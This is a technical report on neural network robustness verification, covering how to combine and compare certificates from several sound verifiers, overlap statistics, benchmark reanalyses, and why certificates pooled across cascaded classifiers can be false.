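The union is smallest when one certified set contains the other and largest when the two sets overlap as little as possible. If two verifiers each certify 60% of the same inputs, the union of their certified sets can cover anywhere from 60% to 100% of them.

Attacks can lower the upper limit on the union of sound verifiers' certified sets, because the fraction of inputs in that union cannot exceed the accuracy under attack. On the wide CIFAR-10 network from VNN-COMP, α,β-CROWN certified 60.28% of the images, and the attack results limit its union with any other sound verifier to 74.61%.

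If a theorem shows that one verifier certifies everything another does, we can calculate their overlap from their certified totals. Lyu and colleagues proved that CROWN-IBP with the tight strategy certifies every input that IBP certifies. On their large CIFAR-10 network, the verified errors were 70.01% for CROWN-IBP and 70.10% for IBP, so the inputs that only CROWN-IBP certifies make up exactly 0.09% of the test set. Without such a theorem, we need both verifiers' verdicts for each input.

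For the one-variable network with ε = 1, we can take ten test inputs and look up the verdicts of IBP and of CROWN with the adaptive slope:

| Group | Inputs | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Both certify | −0.9, −0.5, −0.1 | 3 |
| Only IBP | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 3 |
| Only CROWN | 0.7, 1.5, 4 | 3 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 1 |

Each verifier certifies six of the ten inputs (60%), and together they certify nine (90%). An attack could not have narrowed the range of 60% to 100% here, because the network is robust at all ten inputs.

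### Jaccard, kappa and McNemar

The Jaccard index is the share of the union that both verifiers certify:

J = a/(a + b + c)

The Jaccard index J is 0 if two certified sets have nothing in common and 1 if they are equal. On the ten inputs, it is 3/9, or 1/3. Adding inputs that neither verifier certifies does not change J, because it leaves out d, the number of such inputs. But J alone does not show whether one set contains the other. If one verifier certified nine inputs and the other certified only three of those nine, J would also be 1/3, even though the second verifier would add no certified inputs to the first's.

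Cohen's kappa measures how often two verifiers give the same verdict, compared with how often they would do so by chance. The observed agreement is (a + d)/n. If the verdicts were statistically independent, the expected agreement would be p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Kappa is

κ = (observed − expected)/(1 − expected)

IBP and CROWN agree on four of the ten inputs, so the observed agreement is 0.4. The expected agreement is 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.52, so κ = −0.12/0.48 = −0.25. The two agree less often here than unrelated verifiers with the same certified accuracies would, which is a good sign for combining them, since CROWN tends to succeed where IBP fails.

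Kappa counts joint failures as agreement, so it depends heavily on how many hard inputs the test set contains. Adding ten more inputs between 0.4 and 0.6, which neither verifier certifies, raises kappa from −0.25 to 0.29, although the Jaccard index is still 1/3 and CROWN still adds the same three inputs to IBP's certified set. Kappas from different test sets are therefore hard to compare.

McNemar's test asks whether one verifier would certify more than the other on new inputs from the same source. It uses only the inputs on which the verifiers disagree. If neither is better, b and c should differ only by chance, as heads and tails do in b + c tosses of a fair coin. For large counts, the test statistic is

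(b − c)²/(b + c)

and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. With few disagreements, one computes the coin-toss probability exactly. On the ten inputs, b and c are both 3, so the statistic is 0 and the p-value is 1. There is no evidence that either verifier certifies more, yet they disagree on six inputs out of ten. A high p-value in this test therefore says nothing about whether two certified sets are similar. The test also assumes that the inputs are independent draws, which often fails when researchers pool results from several networks.

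### Dividing the credit among several verifiers

With more than two verifiers, one can ask what each contributes to a portfolio, in which several verifiers work on the same question and the first definite answer counts. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, use two measures for this. Let s(V) be the number of inputs that at least one verifier in the set V settles. The marginal contribution of a verifier v is what the portfolio loses without it:

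MC_v = s(V) − s(V without v)

For IBP and CROWN on the ten inputs, each has a marginal contribution of 9 − 6 = 3.

A verifier's Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is the average number of inputs it adds to the portfolio over all possible orders of adding the verifiers. An input counts only if it was not already certified by the verifiers before it. IBP adds 6 inputs if it comes first and 3 if it comes after CROWN, so its Shapley value is 4.5, and CROWN's is the same. The values always sum to the size of the union, which is 9 here.

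For counts like these, we can average over all orders without listing them. If k verifiers certify an input, each is equally likely to be the first of them to join, so each receives 1/k of a point. IBP gets one point for each of the three inputs that only it certifies and half a point for each of the three it shares with one other verifier.

Adding a third verifier shows how the two measures differ. In the next table, the third verifier is first a second copy of CROWN, then the triangle LP, which certifies all ten inputs. The values are in the same order as the verifiers in the first column.

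| Portfolio | Union | Marginal contributions | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, CROWN | 9 | 3, 3 | 4.5, 4.5 |
| IBP, CROWN, copy of CROWN | 9 | 3, 0, 0 | 4, 2.5, 2.5 |
| IBP, CROWN, triangle LP | 10 | 0, 0, 1 | 2.5, 2.5, 5 |

With two copies of CROWN, each copy has a marginal contribution of 0 because either can replace the other, even though removing both would remove three inputs from the combined set. König and colleagues give this as their reason for reporting Shapley values as well. However, a positive Shapley value does not mean that a verifier adds anything to the combined set. In the last row, the LP makes IBP and CROWN redundant, yet each still has a Shapley value of 2.5.

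The same thing happens in their reanalysis of the 2022 competition. In one category, β-CROWN solved 191 instances, MN-BaB 125 and VeriNet 60, and β-CROWN solved everything that the other two did. Its marginal contribution was 66, so the other two together solved 125, which means that MN-BaB solved all 60 of VeriNet's instances. The three sets are therefore nested, yet VeriNet received 10% of the Shapley credit. For someone who already has one verifier and is thinking of adding another, the relevant measure is c, the number of inputs that only the new one certifies, rather than marginal contribution or Shapley credit.

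### Complete verifiers on 79 networks

König and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons. They collected 41 MNIST and 38 CIFAR-10 classifiers from public repositories, drew 100 images for each, and tested robustness mainly at ε = 0.012. They compared eight complete verifiers, five that run on ordinary processors (CPUs) and three that use graphics processors (GPUs). They allowed each verifier an hour per instance and limited the CPU verifiers to one core and 3 GB of memory. They ran all eight with default settings, as a user without special knowledge would. The experiment took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

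For each dataset, the main results cover the 25 networks whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU, which gives 2,500 instances. The table shows the five verifiers without GPUs. An instance counts as solved if the verifier either proves robustness or finds a counterexample.

| Verifier | MNIST: solved | Marginal | Shapley | CIFAR-10: solved | Marginal | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 16 | 618 | 841 | 31 | 330 |
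| nnenum | 1,754 | 18 | 600 | 76 | 8 | 28 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 20 | 312 | 400 | 0 | 117 |
| Neurify | 871 | 26 | 265 | 915 | 119 | 411 |
| BaBSB | 358 | 23 | 118 | 307 | 0 | 86 |
| At least one | 1,913 | | | 972 | | |

On MNIST, ranking the verifiers by marginal contribution almost reverses their ranking by number of instances solved. BaBSB solved by far the fewest instances (358), but it was the only verifier to solve 23 of them, compared with 16 of 1,799 for VeriNet.

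They then combined the two verifiers with the highest Shapley values on each dataset. They gave each verifier in a pair half an hour per instance, so that the pair used no more processor time than a single verifier with a one-hour limit. On MNIST, VeriNet and nnenum together solved 1,817 instances, 18 more than VeriNet alone. On CIFAR-10, Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963, 48 more than Neurify alone.

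These figures bound the overlap closely. On CIFAR-10, only nnenum solved 8 of the 972 instances, so Neurify and VeriNet together solved at most 964, even with an hour each. They had already solved 963 with half an hour each. Subtracting this combined count from the sum of their individual totals, 915 and 841, leaves 792 or 793 instances that both solved, for a Jaccard index of 0.82. On MNIST, the same reasoning puts the union of VeriNet and nnenum between 1,817 and 1,844, and their Jaccard index between 0.93 and 0.96. The index for IBP and CROWN on the ten inputs was 0.33. The best pairs mostly solved the same instances, although König and colleagues describe the complementarity of the verifiers as strong.

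That is what one would expect from complete verifiers, whose solved sets drift together as the time limit grows.

Instead of running every verifier in a portfolio in parallel, one can train a model to predict, from features of the instance, which verifier will succeed, and run only that one. This selector can certify at most the union of the verifiers' certified sets. According to König and colleagues, nobody had yet developed suitable features for neural network verification problems.

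### How much of the complementarity is in certificates

Together, the five verifiers solved 972 CIFAR-10 instances, 946 by finding counterexamples and 26 by proving robustness. König and colleagues also count each verifier's proofs separately. They report 26 for nnenum, 20 each for Neurify and VeriNet, 6 for Marabou and none for BaBSB. The certified set of nnenum therefore contains those of the other four, although nnenum solved the fewest CIFAR-10 instances overall (76).

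Neurify and VeriNet, the pair that did best on CIFAR-10, gained very few certificates from each other. Neurify had already proved 20 of the 26 certified instances, so at most 6 of the pair's 48 additional instances were proved robust. The rest had counterexamples, which a separate attack might have found without a second verifier.

Counterexamples matter less on MNIST, where they make up 169 of the 1,913 solved instances, but they still change which verifier comes first. VeriNet found 124 and nnenum 68. On certificates alone, nnenum leads VeriNet by 1,686 to 1,675. The published totals imply that VeriNet would add at most 34 certificates to nnenum's, and possibly none.

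The GPU verifiers provide better evidence of complementary certificates. BaDNB proved 86 robust CIFAR-10 instances and β-CROWN proved 61, and each proved some that no other verifier did. Both are complete, so when one failed to prove an instance that the other proved, the cause must have been the time limit or a technical failure.

### Formats, memory and time

Technical failures were common. On CIFAR-10, four of the five verifiers without GPUs returned miscellaneous errors on exactly 1,400 of the 2,500 instances, mostly because of the structure of the network. Since each network supplies 100 instances, 14 whole networks were apparently unusable for each of these verifiers. If so, the instances are far from independent, and McNemar's test would count one missing software feature as 100 separate pieces of evidence.

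On MNIST, Neurify returned such errors on 1,000 instances. Most of its failures came from networks whose input images had three dimensions, while Neurify accepts only two or four. Any measure of complementarity counts these instances in favor of the other verifiers, even though the difference has nothing to do with how well Neurify computes bounds. A second verifier would still help a user with that file format, but might not if the user could convert the file.

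The two leading verifiers on MNIST failed for different reasons. With a 3 GB memory limit, all 746 of nnenum's failures were due to memory, whereas VeriNet ran out of time on 697 instances and out of memory on only 4. When König and colleagues raised the limit to 30 GB, both verifiers failed only by running out of time, nnenum on 667 instances and VeriNet on 647. VeriNet thus solved 54 more instances than before, although only 4 of its earlier failures were due to memory. Something else must have differed between the runs, and its effect on VeriNet alone was larger than the 18 instances that VeriNet gained from sharing its time with nnenum.

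Among the GPU verifiers, software support explains nearly all of the complementarity on MNIST. The results were:

| Verifier | Solved | Miscellaneous errors | Other failures | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 2,247 | 251 | 2 | 0 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 301 | 96 | 18 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 1,312 | 0 | 8 |

BaDNB solved every instance on which it did not return an error. β-CROWN missed 61 instances that at least one of the others solved, and at least 59 of these misses were errors. β-CROWN also solved the most instances, but its marginal contribution is 0 because MN-BaB or BaDNB also solved each of them. König and colleagues put MN-BaB's relative marginal contribution at 0.69, which is 18 divided by 26, the sum of the last column. Both numbers are small relative to the 2,500 instances in the set.

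Complementarity also changes with the radius. At ε = 0.012, Marabou accounts for 19% of the summed marginal contributions of the five CPU-based verifiers on MNIST. Over nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04, it accounts for 44%, and it alone solved 784 of the 22,500 instances. Its share rises steeply towards the larger radii, where it catches up with verifiers that are well ahead of it at small radii. A portfolio chosen at one radius may therefore be a poor choice at another.

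Budgets are also harder to compare when the verifiers need different hardware. König and colleagues used cloud prices to set the same spending limit for every verifier, which cut the GPU verifiers' time limit by a factor of 46.9. The GPU verifiers were still the most economical in many settings, but over the nine radii, Marabou, which needs no GPU, again had the largest marginal contribution on MNIST.

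### Per-instance results from the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP removes some of these technical differences, because developers know the benchmarks in advance and adapt their tools to them. The competition also publishes every tool's verdict and running time on every instance. In the results that Ladner and colleagues report, α,β-CROWN settled every instance in 13 of the 24 regular-track benchmarks, so no other tool could add a certificate on those 13.

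On harder benchmarks, the per-instance times provide information that is missing from the totals. The counts in this table include only proofs. ACAS Xu is a set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with five inputs. CORA is an image benchmark with a short time limit, averaging 30 seconds. "Certified training" refers to the benchmark of 60 difficult instances from the six image classifiers mentioned earlier.

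| Benchmark | First tool | Second tool | Only first | Both | Only second | Union | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | α,β-CROWN (25) | Bright (23) | 3 | 22 | 1 | 26 | 0.85 |
| Certified training | Vibecheck (22) | NeuralSAT (16) | 8 | 14 | 2 | 24 | 0.58 |
| ACAS Xu | Bright (133) | NNV (130) | 5 | 128 | 2 | 135 | 0.95 |
| ACAS Xu | Agate (85) | SuperSimple (54) | 31 | 54 | 0 | 85 | 0.64 |

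On the CORA benchmark, Bright certified one instance in less than five seconds that neither α,β-CROWN nor any other tool settled in time. Bright came seventh in the competition and α,β-CROWN came first. The two tools use many of the same published methods for computing bounds, but Bright can also pass parts of a problem to an exact solver. That may be why it succeeded, although the results don't show which component was responsible. One extra certificate among 180 instances is a small gain. α,β-CROWN certified three instances that Bright did not, but three against one gives a p-value of 0.63 in McNemar's exact test, so these results alone don't show that α,β-CROWN certifies more instances of this kind.

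Vibecheck and NeuralSAT overlap much less on the certified-training benchmark. Adding NeuralSAT to Vibecheck raises the number of certificates from 22 to 24. But α,β-CROWN certified 27, including all of those 24, so the other two have marginal contributions of 0 in a portfolio with it.

This containment partly results from how the benchmark was built. Ladner and colleagues explain that its author first ran α,β-CROWN on all test images for 1,000 seconds each and then sampled instances by running time. Of the 60 instances, α,β-CROWN had settled 42 in that first run and timed out on the other 18, none of which any tool certified in the competition. A sample built around another verifier's successes might have shown less complete containment. Inputs for measuring complementarity should therefore be chosen without looking at any of the verifiers' results.

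The Jaccard index should be reported with separate counts of the inputs that only one verifier certifies, because the index doesn't show how many certificates each verifier adds to the other's. Agate and SuperSimple have an index of 0.64, and SuperSimple adds no certificates to Agate's. Vibecheck and NeuralSAT have a lower index, 0.58, and NeuralSAT adds two certificates to Vibecheck's.

Agate's result is also surprising because it computes interval bounds, which are usually much looser than the bounds SuperSimple gets by running CROWN and then α-CROWN. But Agate also splits the input region into smaller boxes and bounds each one separately, while SuperSimple does not split. With only five inputs, splitting quickly makes the boxes small enough for interval bounds to succeed. This would be impractical for an image with thousands of pixels, and on the CORA benchmark SuperSimple certified 21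 instances and Agate none.

A tool's overall rank can hide a large contribution on one type of network. ACT came tenth in the regular track, but on the vision transformer benchmark it reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. Since ACT covered every instance, the totals determine the two-by-two table, with 123 instances proved by both tools and 77 by ACT alone. If ACT's proofs are sound, this is by far the largest gain over α,β-CROWN on any benchmark in the regular track.

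### Counting inputs that only IBP or only CROWN certifies

None of these results isolates the disagreement between plain IBP and plain CROWN. König and colleagues tested only complete verifiers, and Agate and SuperSimple, the nearest pair in the competition, differ in splitting as well as in bounds.

The totals for IBP and CROWN on trained networks leave a wide range of possible overlaps between their certified sets. On Zhang, Chen and colleagues' IBP-trained MNIST network, IBP certified 89.32% of the test images and CROWN certified 34.74%. Images that only IBP certified therefore make up between 54.58% and 65.26% of the test set, and images that only CROWN certified make up between 0% and 10.68%. At the upper ends of these ranges, the two verifiers together would certify the entire test set, while at the lower ends CROWN would add nothing to IBP's certified set.

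Tjeng and colleagues came closer to the kind of count needed, though for a different pair of verifiers. Their complete verifier failed to certify 372 MNIST images that an earlier incomplete verifier had certified. That number is one cell of a two-by-two table showing how many images both verifiers, only one, or neither certified, and it can't be calculated from their certified accuracies alone.

For IBP and CROWN, filling in the table requires little more than saving both verdicts for every picture. On the MNIST classifier that Lyu and colleagues timed, adding IBP to a CROWN run would increase the computation by only about 2%, so even a few certificates that only IBP finds would justify running it. Adding CROWN to an IBP run would multiply the computation by more than 40, so whether it is worthwhile depends on where the true figure lies between 0% and 10.68%.

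## What it means to report inputs certified by either verifier

Suppose IBP certifies 60 of 100 test pictures, CROWN certifies 55, and 70 pictures are certified by at least one of them. The network is then robust on at least 70 of the 100, provided that both verifiers check the same property. Maleki and colleagues use this reasoning in their cascading verification method, which counts an input as certified as soon as one verifier certifies it. Certificates from different tools or papers may cover slightly different properties.

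### The argument

Let C₁ and C₂ be the certified sets of two verifiers and R the robust set. The argument has two premises:

C₁ ⊆ R

C₂ ⊆ R

By assumption, C₁ and C₂ are both subsets of R. Every input in C₁ ∪ C₂ belongs to at least one of them, so C₁ ∪ C₂ ⊆ R. The same reasoning applies to any number of verifiers.

The verifiers do not have to use similar methods, be equally tight or agree with each other. At x₀ = 0.1 on the one-variable network with ε = 1, IBP's lower bound is 0.3 and CROWN's is −0.5. Both are correct, since the true minimum is 0.4. CROWN's failure to certify the input is not evidence against IBP's proof, and only a counterexample would be. An input may also be robust even if every verifier fails on it, as IBP and CROWN both do at x₀ = 0.5.

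Each premise states that a verifier is sound, which rules out some tools. SobolBox, an entry in the 2026 competition, infers its proofs from sampled outputs, and Ladner and colleagues quote its developer's description of them as "high-confidence but unsound". The premises also require R to be the same set in both, which is easier to overlook. R depends on the network, the allowed perturbations, the property and the arithmetic.

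### What "the same robust set" requires

A certificate concerns the function that a network computes, so it does not carry over to a modified copy. On an MNIST network with 500 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier certified 69.19% of the test pictures and ran out of time on 16.45%. They then set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second layer's to zero. The ordinary test error hardly changed, from 4.18% to 4.22%, but the verifier certified 81.74% of the pictures and timed out on only 3.23%. The extra certificates apply to the pruned network, and it would be a mistake to add them to the original's, as it would be for any two different classifiers.

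The weights may differ, however, as long as the network computes the same function. The one-variable margin has two equivalent forms, and at ε = 1 IBP certifies the inputs below 0.4 with one set of weights and those above 0.6 with the other. Every certificate holds for both forms, so combining the two runs certifies more inputs than either run alone. Relusplitter, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, rewrites networks into equivalent ones that are harder to verify. In exact arithmetic, a proof for the original network also holds for the rewritten one.

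Preprocessing is also part of the function. Many image classifiers subtract a mean from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation before the first layer. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a change of 2/255 after this step corresponds to a change of 0.5/255 in the picture. If one verifier applies ε before this step and another applies it after, the same value of ε gives different radii in the picture.

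Combining certificates for different radii can mislabel an input as robust. If the constant in the one-variable margin is lowered from 0.4 to −0.2, the network is correct only for x above 0.2. At ε = 0.5, CROWN certifies x₀ = 1 with a bound of 0.3. At ε = 1, the ball around this input contains x = 0, which the network misclassifies. Pooling the certificates for both radii under the label "ε = 1" would therefore include x₀ = 1, which is not robust at that radius.

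Combining certificates that use different norms causes the same error. The margin 1.5 − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) is positive throughout the ℓ2 ball of radius 1 around the origin, but it is −0.5 at (1, 1), a corner of the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1. The mismatch grows with the number of pixels. For a 784-pixel MNIST image, the largest ℓ∞ ball inside a certified ℓ2 ball has only 1/28 of its radius.

Even with the same norm and radius, the sets of allowed altered pictures can differ at the edges of the pixel range. Tjeng and colleagues require every pixel to stay between 0 and 1, while Maleki and colleagues' definition has no such limit. On MNIST, where much of the background is exactly 0, the limit removes half of the allowed range for each of those pixels. A proof for the larger set, without the limit, also covers the smaller one, but not vice versa.

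Certificates for different perturbation sets P₁ and P₂ can still be combined, but an input certified by at least one verifier is only guaranteed to be robust to changes that lie in both sets. For example, inputs certified at either ε = 0.1 or ε = 0.2 in the same norm can be counted together as robust at ε = 0.1. If both verifiers certify an input, it is robust to every change in either set, so an input certified for both an ℓ∞ and an ℓ2 ball is robust to both kinds of change.

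The two verifiers must also prove the same property. Some verifiers prove only that the prediction never changes, not that it is correct, so they can certify a picture that the network misclassifies throughout the ball. Definitions also differ on ties. In Tjeng and colleagues' formulation, an adversarial example needs a rival class with a strictly higher score, whereas this report requires a positive margin for robustness. With the constant at −0.2 and ε = 1, the smallest margin around x₀ = 1.2 is 0, so this input is robust under their definition but not under this report's.

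Two verifiers given the same specification file may not check exactly the same property. Ladner and colleagues explain that version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the competition's format for specifications, had no well-defined syntax and no standard parser. Each team wrote its own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different files. Version 2.0, which the competition introduced in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers.

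Finally, many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds its results. In the usual 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 10 are about 0.000001 apart. If two scores near 10 differ by a tenth of that, rounding can make them equal or reverse their order. A network can therefore be robust in exact arithmetic but not on a particular computer. PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, so its certificates apply to a slightly different function from those of a tool that ignores rounding.

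The competition reduces this problem by running every counterexample in one fixed software environment. A tool still earns points if the resulting output satisfies the constraints only to within 0.0001, so opposite answers to a borderline problem can both earn points.

### What the size of the union measures

The unpruned MNIST network gives a real case in which the premises appear to hold. Besides their own complete verifier, Tjeng and colleagues report results from an earlier verifier based on a semidefinite relaxation, for the same network and ε = 0.1. The earlier verifier had certified 65.23% of the pictures, including the 372 mentioned before on which the complete verifier timed out. With 10,000 test pictures, these figures determine both the union and the intersection:

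| Pictures | Share of the test set |
|---|---|
| Certified by both verifiers | 61.51% |
| Certified by the earlier verifier | 65.23% |
| Certified by the complete verifier | 69.19% |
| Certified by at least one | 72.91% |
| Correct, with no adversarial example found | 85.64% |

The first four figures are lower bounds on the network's robust accuracy, and the union gives the highest one. Compared with the complete verifier alone, the union reduces the undecided share from 16.45% to 12.73%. Combining the verifiers' results does not change the network's robustness. The union's 72.91% is not a score for either verifier, since neither can certify that many pictures under its own settings.

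The intersection is also sound, because every input in it belongs to C₁. But reporting only the intersection's 61.51% would discard valid proofs for 1,140 images. The intersection is useful when the verifiers covered different perturbations, as above, or when one of them may be unsound, because it remains sound as long as either verifier is.

Anyone used to testing networks with attacks may expect the worst result over several verifiers to be the safe one to report. With attacks, taking the worst case is correct. An input survives only if every attack fails, so the surviving set is the intersection of the sets that survive each attack. For certificates, the same logic leads to the union, because one proof is enough to show that an input is robust, just as one counterexample is enough to show that it is not. If A₁ and A₂ are the sets of correctly classified inputs that survive two attacks,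 then

C₁ ∩ C₂ ⊆ C₁ ∪ C₂ ⊆ R ⊆ A₁ ∩ A₂ ⊆ A₁

The lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy can meet. On a network trained with an LP-based method, Maleki and colleagues' LP verifier certified 82% of the pictures at ε = 0.1 and their SDP verifier certified 88%, while PGD broke 12%. This shows, without a complete verifier, that the robust accuracy on these pictures is exactly 88%.

The gain can also be larger than one would expect from two verifiers of unequal strength. In another of their tests, the LP certified 14% of the pictures, the SDP 22%, and the two together 36%. Since 14 and 22 add up to 36, the verifiers had no certified picture in common, although the SDP was supposed to be tighter. Maleki and colleagues explain that the SDP solver often failed to converge. All the percentages they report for certified pictures are even, which would fit a sample of 50, so the gain of 14 points may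 be only seven pictures.

### How much timeouts leave open

If a complete verifier times out on some inputs, those are the only inputs that another sound verifier can add to its certified set. Ladner and colleagues list the results of α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture, on 10,000 test pictures for each of six networks. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified pictures, and the sum would be the robust accuracy if every timed-out picture were robust. TinyImageNet is a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes.

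| Network | Certified | Timed out | Robust accuracy at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, standard width | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, standard width | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, standard width | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wide | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

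On the first network, 1,646 of the 10,000 pictures are misclassified even without a perturbation. α,β-CROWN certified 6,604 and timed out on 658, which leaves 1,092 correctly classified pictures for which it presumably found counterexamples. Another verifier can add at most 658 certified pictures. About 86% of the correctly classified pictures that α,β-CROWN settled were robust, but the rate for the 658 is hard to guess because they are the difficult ones.

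### Cheap verifiers first

Computing a union does not require running every verifier on every input. Once a verifier has certified an input, the others can skip it. If a verifier takes T₁ seconds per input and certifies a share p₁, and the next one takes T₂ seconds, the average cost per input is

T₁ + (1 − p₁)·T₂

This is the two-verifier case of a formula by Maleki and colleagues, which assumes that the remaining inputs take as long as the average input. At ε = 0.1, their SDP verifier needed 329 minutes per input. They report 190.8 minutes for the combination on a network where the LP had already certified 42% of inputs, and 59.2 minutes on one where it had certified 82%. The formula gives exactly these values if the LP's own time is negligible, so the figures look calculated rather than measured. If the inputs that the LP cannot certify take the SDP longer than average, the true saving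 is smaller.

Total running time is lower when the verifier that certifies more inputs per second (the one with the larger p/T) runs first, and this is not always the faster verifier. On the MNIST classifier timed earlier, CROWN took about 42 times as long as IBP, so IBP should go first unless CROWN certifies more than 42 times as many images.

Running a faster verifier first can even increase the total time. Maleki and colleagues also split the SDP into three versions with progressively more constraints, which certified 42%, 88% and 88% of the pictures and took 104, 152 and 329 minutes per picture. Running the three in sequence took 231 minutes per picture on average. The loosest version reduced the average time spent on the second by 42%, or 64 minutes, but took 104 minutes itself. Skipping it reduced the overall average to 192 minutes. Because these certified sets are nested, the sequence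 could never certify more than its tightest version, so its only possible benefit was saving time.

Several competition tools combine methods internally. SuperSimple first searches for counterexamples with PGD, then tries CROWN and finally α-CROWN. NNV also starts by searching for counterexamples, then moves from loose approximations to exact analysis. Searching first makes sense because no verifier can certify an input for which an attack has already found a counterexample.

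Kaulen and colleagues use the same approach to compare training methods. For each method and benchmark, they train up to 300 networks with different settings and estimate certified accuracy with IBP, then CROWN-IBP, then CROWN, running each verifier only on inputs that the faster ones failed to certify. With the usual adaptive slopes, none of the three is guaranteed to certify everything the others do, so the sequence can certify more inputs than CROWN alone, and it also saves time. They then keep the networks that no other network from the same method matches or beats on both ordinary and certified accuracy. They pick one network from each group of very similar ones and verify it using α,β-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

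This makes a large search feasible, but it favours networks that the three fast verifiers handle well. A network that is robust but needs case splits would get a low score in the first stage and might never reach α,β-CROWN. Kaulen and colleagues might accept this, since they want the field to aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of gaining a few certificates through ever longer time limits.

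Their own results support shorter limits for this purpose. On CIFAR-10, a 100-second limit selected the same best networks as a 1,000-second limit. At ε = 2/255, it cut verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours for one training method and from 1,585 to 227 hours for another. These are reductions by a factor of six or seven, although they describe the saving as more than an order of magnitude. The longer limit still helps when estimating how robust a particular network is, because every additional proof or counterexample narrows the range.

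### Objections to reporting a union

If one research group runs five verifiers on its network and another runs only one, the first network gains an advantage unrelated to its robustness. This is a good reason to use the same verifiers, settings and time limits for all networks in a comparison. Kaulen and colleagues do so for the networks they train, but their comparison with earlier papers involves different verifiers. They used α,β-CROWN, while the earlier papers used Oval or MN-BaB. For SABR on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they report gains of more than one percentage point in both ordinary and certified accuracy. The verifier cannot affect ordinary accuracy, but it may explain part of the gain in certified accuracy.

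Using the same verifier for every network can also make a comparison unfair. Maleki and colleagues' LP verifier certified 42% of the images on a network trained with an SDP-based method and 82% on the LP-trained network, which makes the second look about twice as robust. Counting images certified by either the LP or the SDP verifier gives 88% for both networks. Maleki and colleagues call this combination "model-agnostic", meaning that its results do not depend on how the network was trained. That claim is too strong for two verifiers, because a robust network that suits neither relaxation would still have few images certified.

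Running the same verifier with the same time limit on two networks may still not show which has higher robust accuracy, as with the standard and wide CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255. The possible ranges of robust accuracy also overlap for the other two pairs in the table above.

Another objection is that a union hides how much computation it took and how many inputs each tool certified. Publishing these figures would fix this, and they are just as necessary for a single tool, which may itself combine several methods. Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, combines bound propagation, zonotopes, an exact solver and case splitting under one name. When verifiers run in sequence, though, the number of inputs credited to each one depends on the order. On the ten inputs used earlier to measure overlap, IBP is credited with six and CROWN with three if IBP runs first, and the reverse if CROWN runs first.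 Measuring the overlap requires running every verifier on every input, or at least on a random sample.

Which figure to report also depends on how the certificates will be used. Some systems might verify each new input before acting on it. Such a system can use only the certificates that its own verifier finds in the time available, so the relevant figure is that verifier's certified accuracy under the same time limit. If an SDP solver takes more than five hours to find a proof, a car cannot use that proof to decide whether to brake. The system also does not have the correct label, so it can verify only that the prediction is stable. But if the goal is to measure the network's robustness on a fixed test set, a proof is valid no matter who computed it or how long it took, and nobody has to repeat it when the network is in use.

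### What a report should state

Readers must be able to check that all the certificates concern the same robust set. For this, the report must state the exact network and its preprocessing, the norm, radius and permitted pixel range, the property, and the arithmetic that each proof assumes. It must also state how many test inputs there were and how they were chosen. For each verifier, it should give the version, settings, hardware, time limit, place in the order in which the verifiers ran, and number of inputs certified. Publishing the verdict for every input lets others add their own certificates later.

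Researchers should also report whether they used the test set to choose the network. Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test set, as is common in the field, then repeated the tuning for CIFAR-10 on separate validation data and always got worse results. Trying more verifiers on a finished network does not inflate the result in this way, because each certificate is a proof about one image and holds even if other verifiers failed on that image.

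Undecided inputs should be counted separately from those with a counterexample. For the first CIFAR-10 network in the table, the results can be reported clearly as follows: α,β-CROWN certified 6,604 of 10,000 test images at ε = 2/255 in the ℓ∞ norm within 1,000 seconds each, 2,738 are misclassified or have a counterexample, and 658 remain undecided. If a second verifier then certified 50 of the 658, the totals would become 6,654 certified and 608 undecided, with the 50 credited to the second verifier.

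## Why certificates for different classifiers cannot simply be pooled

Merging the certificates of two sound verifiers is safe when both check the same network, because both certified sets then lie inside that network's robust set. Two different networks each have their own robust set, R₁ and R₂. If sound verifiers certify the inputs in C₁ for the first network and those in C₂ for the second, C₁ ∪ C₂ is only guaranteed to lie inside R₁ ∪ R₂, the inputs at which at least one of the networks is robust. Using these certificates requires choosing which network answers, and an adversary who changes the input may change that choice too.

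### The cascade

Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) proposed a cascade of networks in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*. They noticed that training against certified bounds restricts a network so much that many of its weights become zero. So they trained several networks in sequence, each only on the examples that the earlier ones could not certify. To classify an input, the cascade checks the networks in order, returns the prediction of the first one certified at that input, and reports the input as certified. If none is certified, it returns the last network's prediction without a certificate.

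Wong and colleagues reported that, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, a cascade lowered the robust error (the share of images not both correctly classified and certified) from 46.11% to 36.41% but raised the ordinary error from 31.72% to 35.93%.

Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, prove that a cascade's certificate can be false even if every verifier in it is sound. (Maleki and colleagues' cascade is not affected, since all its verifiers examine one network.) The proof uses two networks and two inputs, x and x′, at most ε apart:

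| Input | First network | Second network | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | y′, not certified | y, certified | y, certified |
| x′ | y′, certified | y, not certified | y′, certified |

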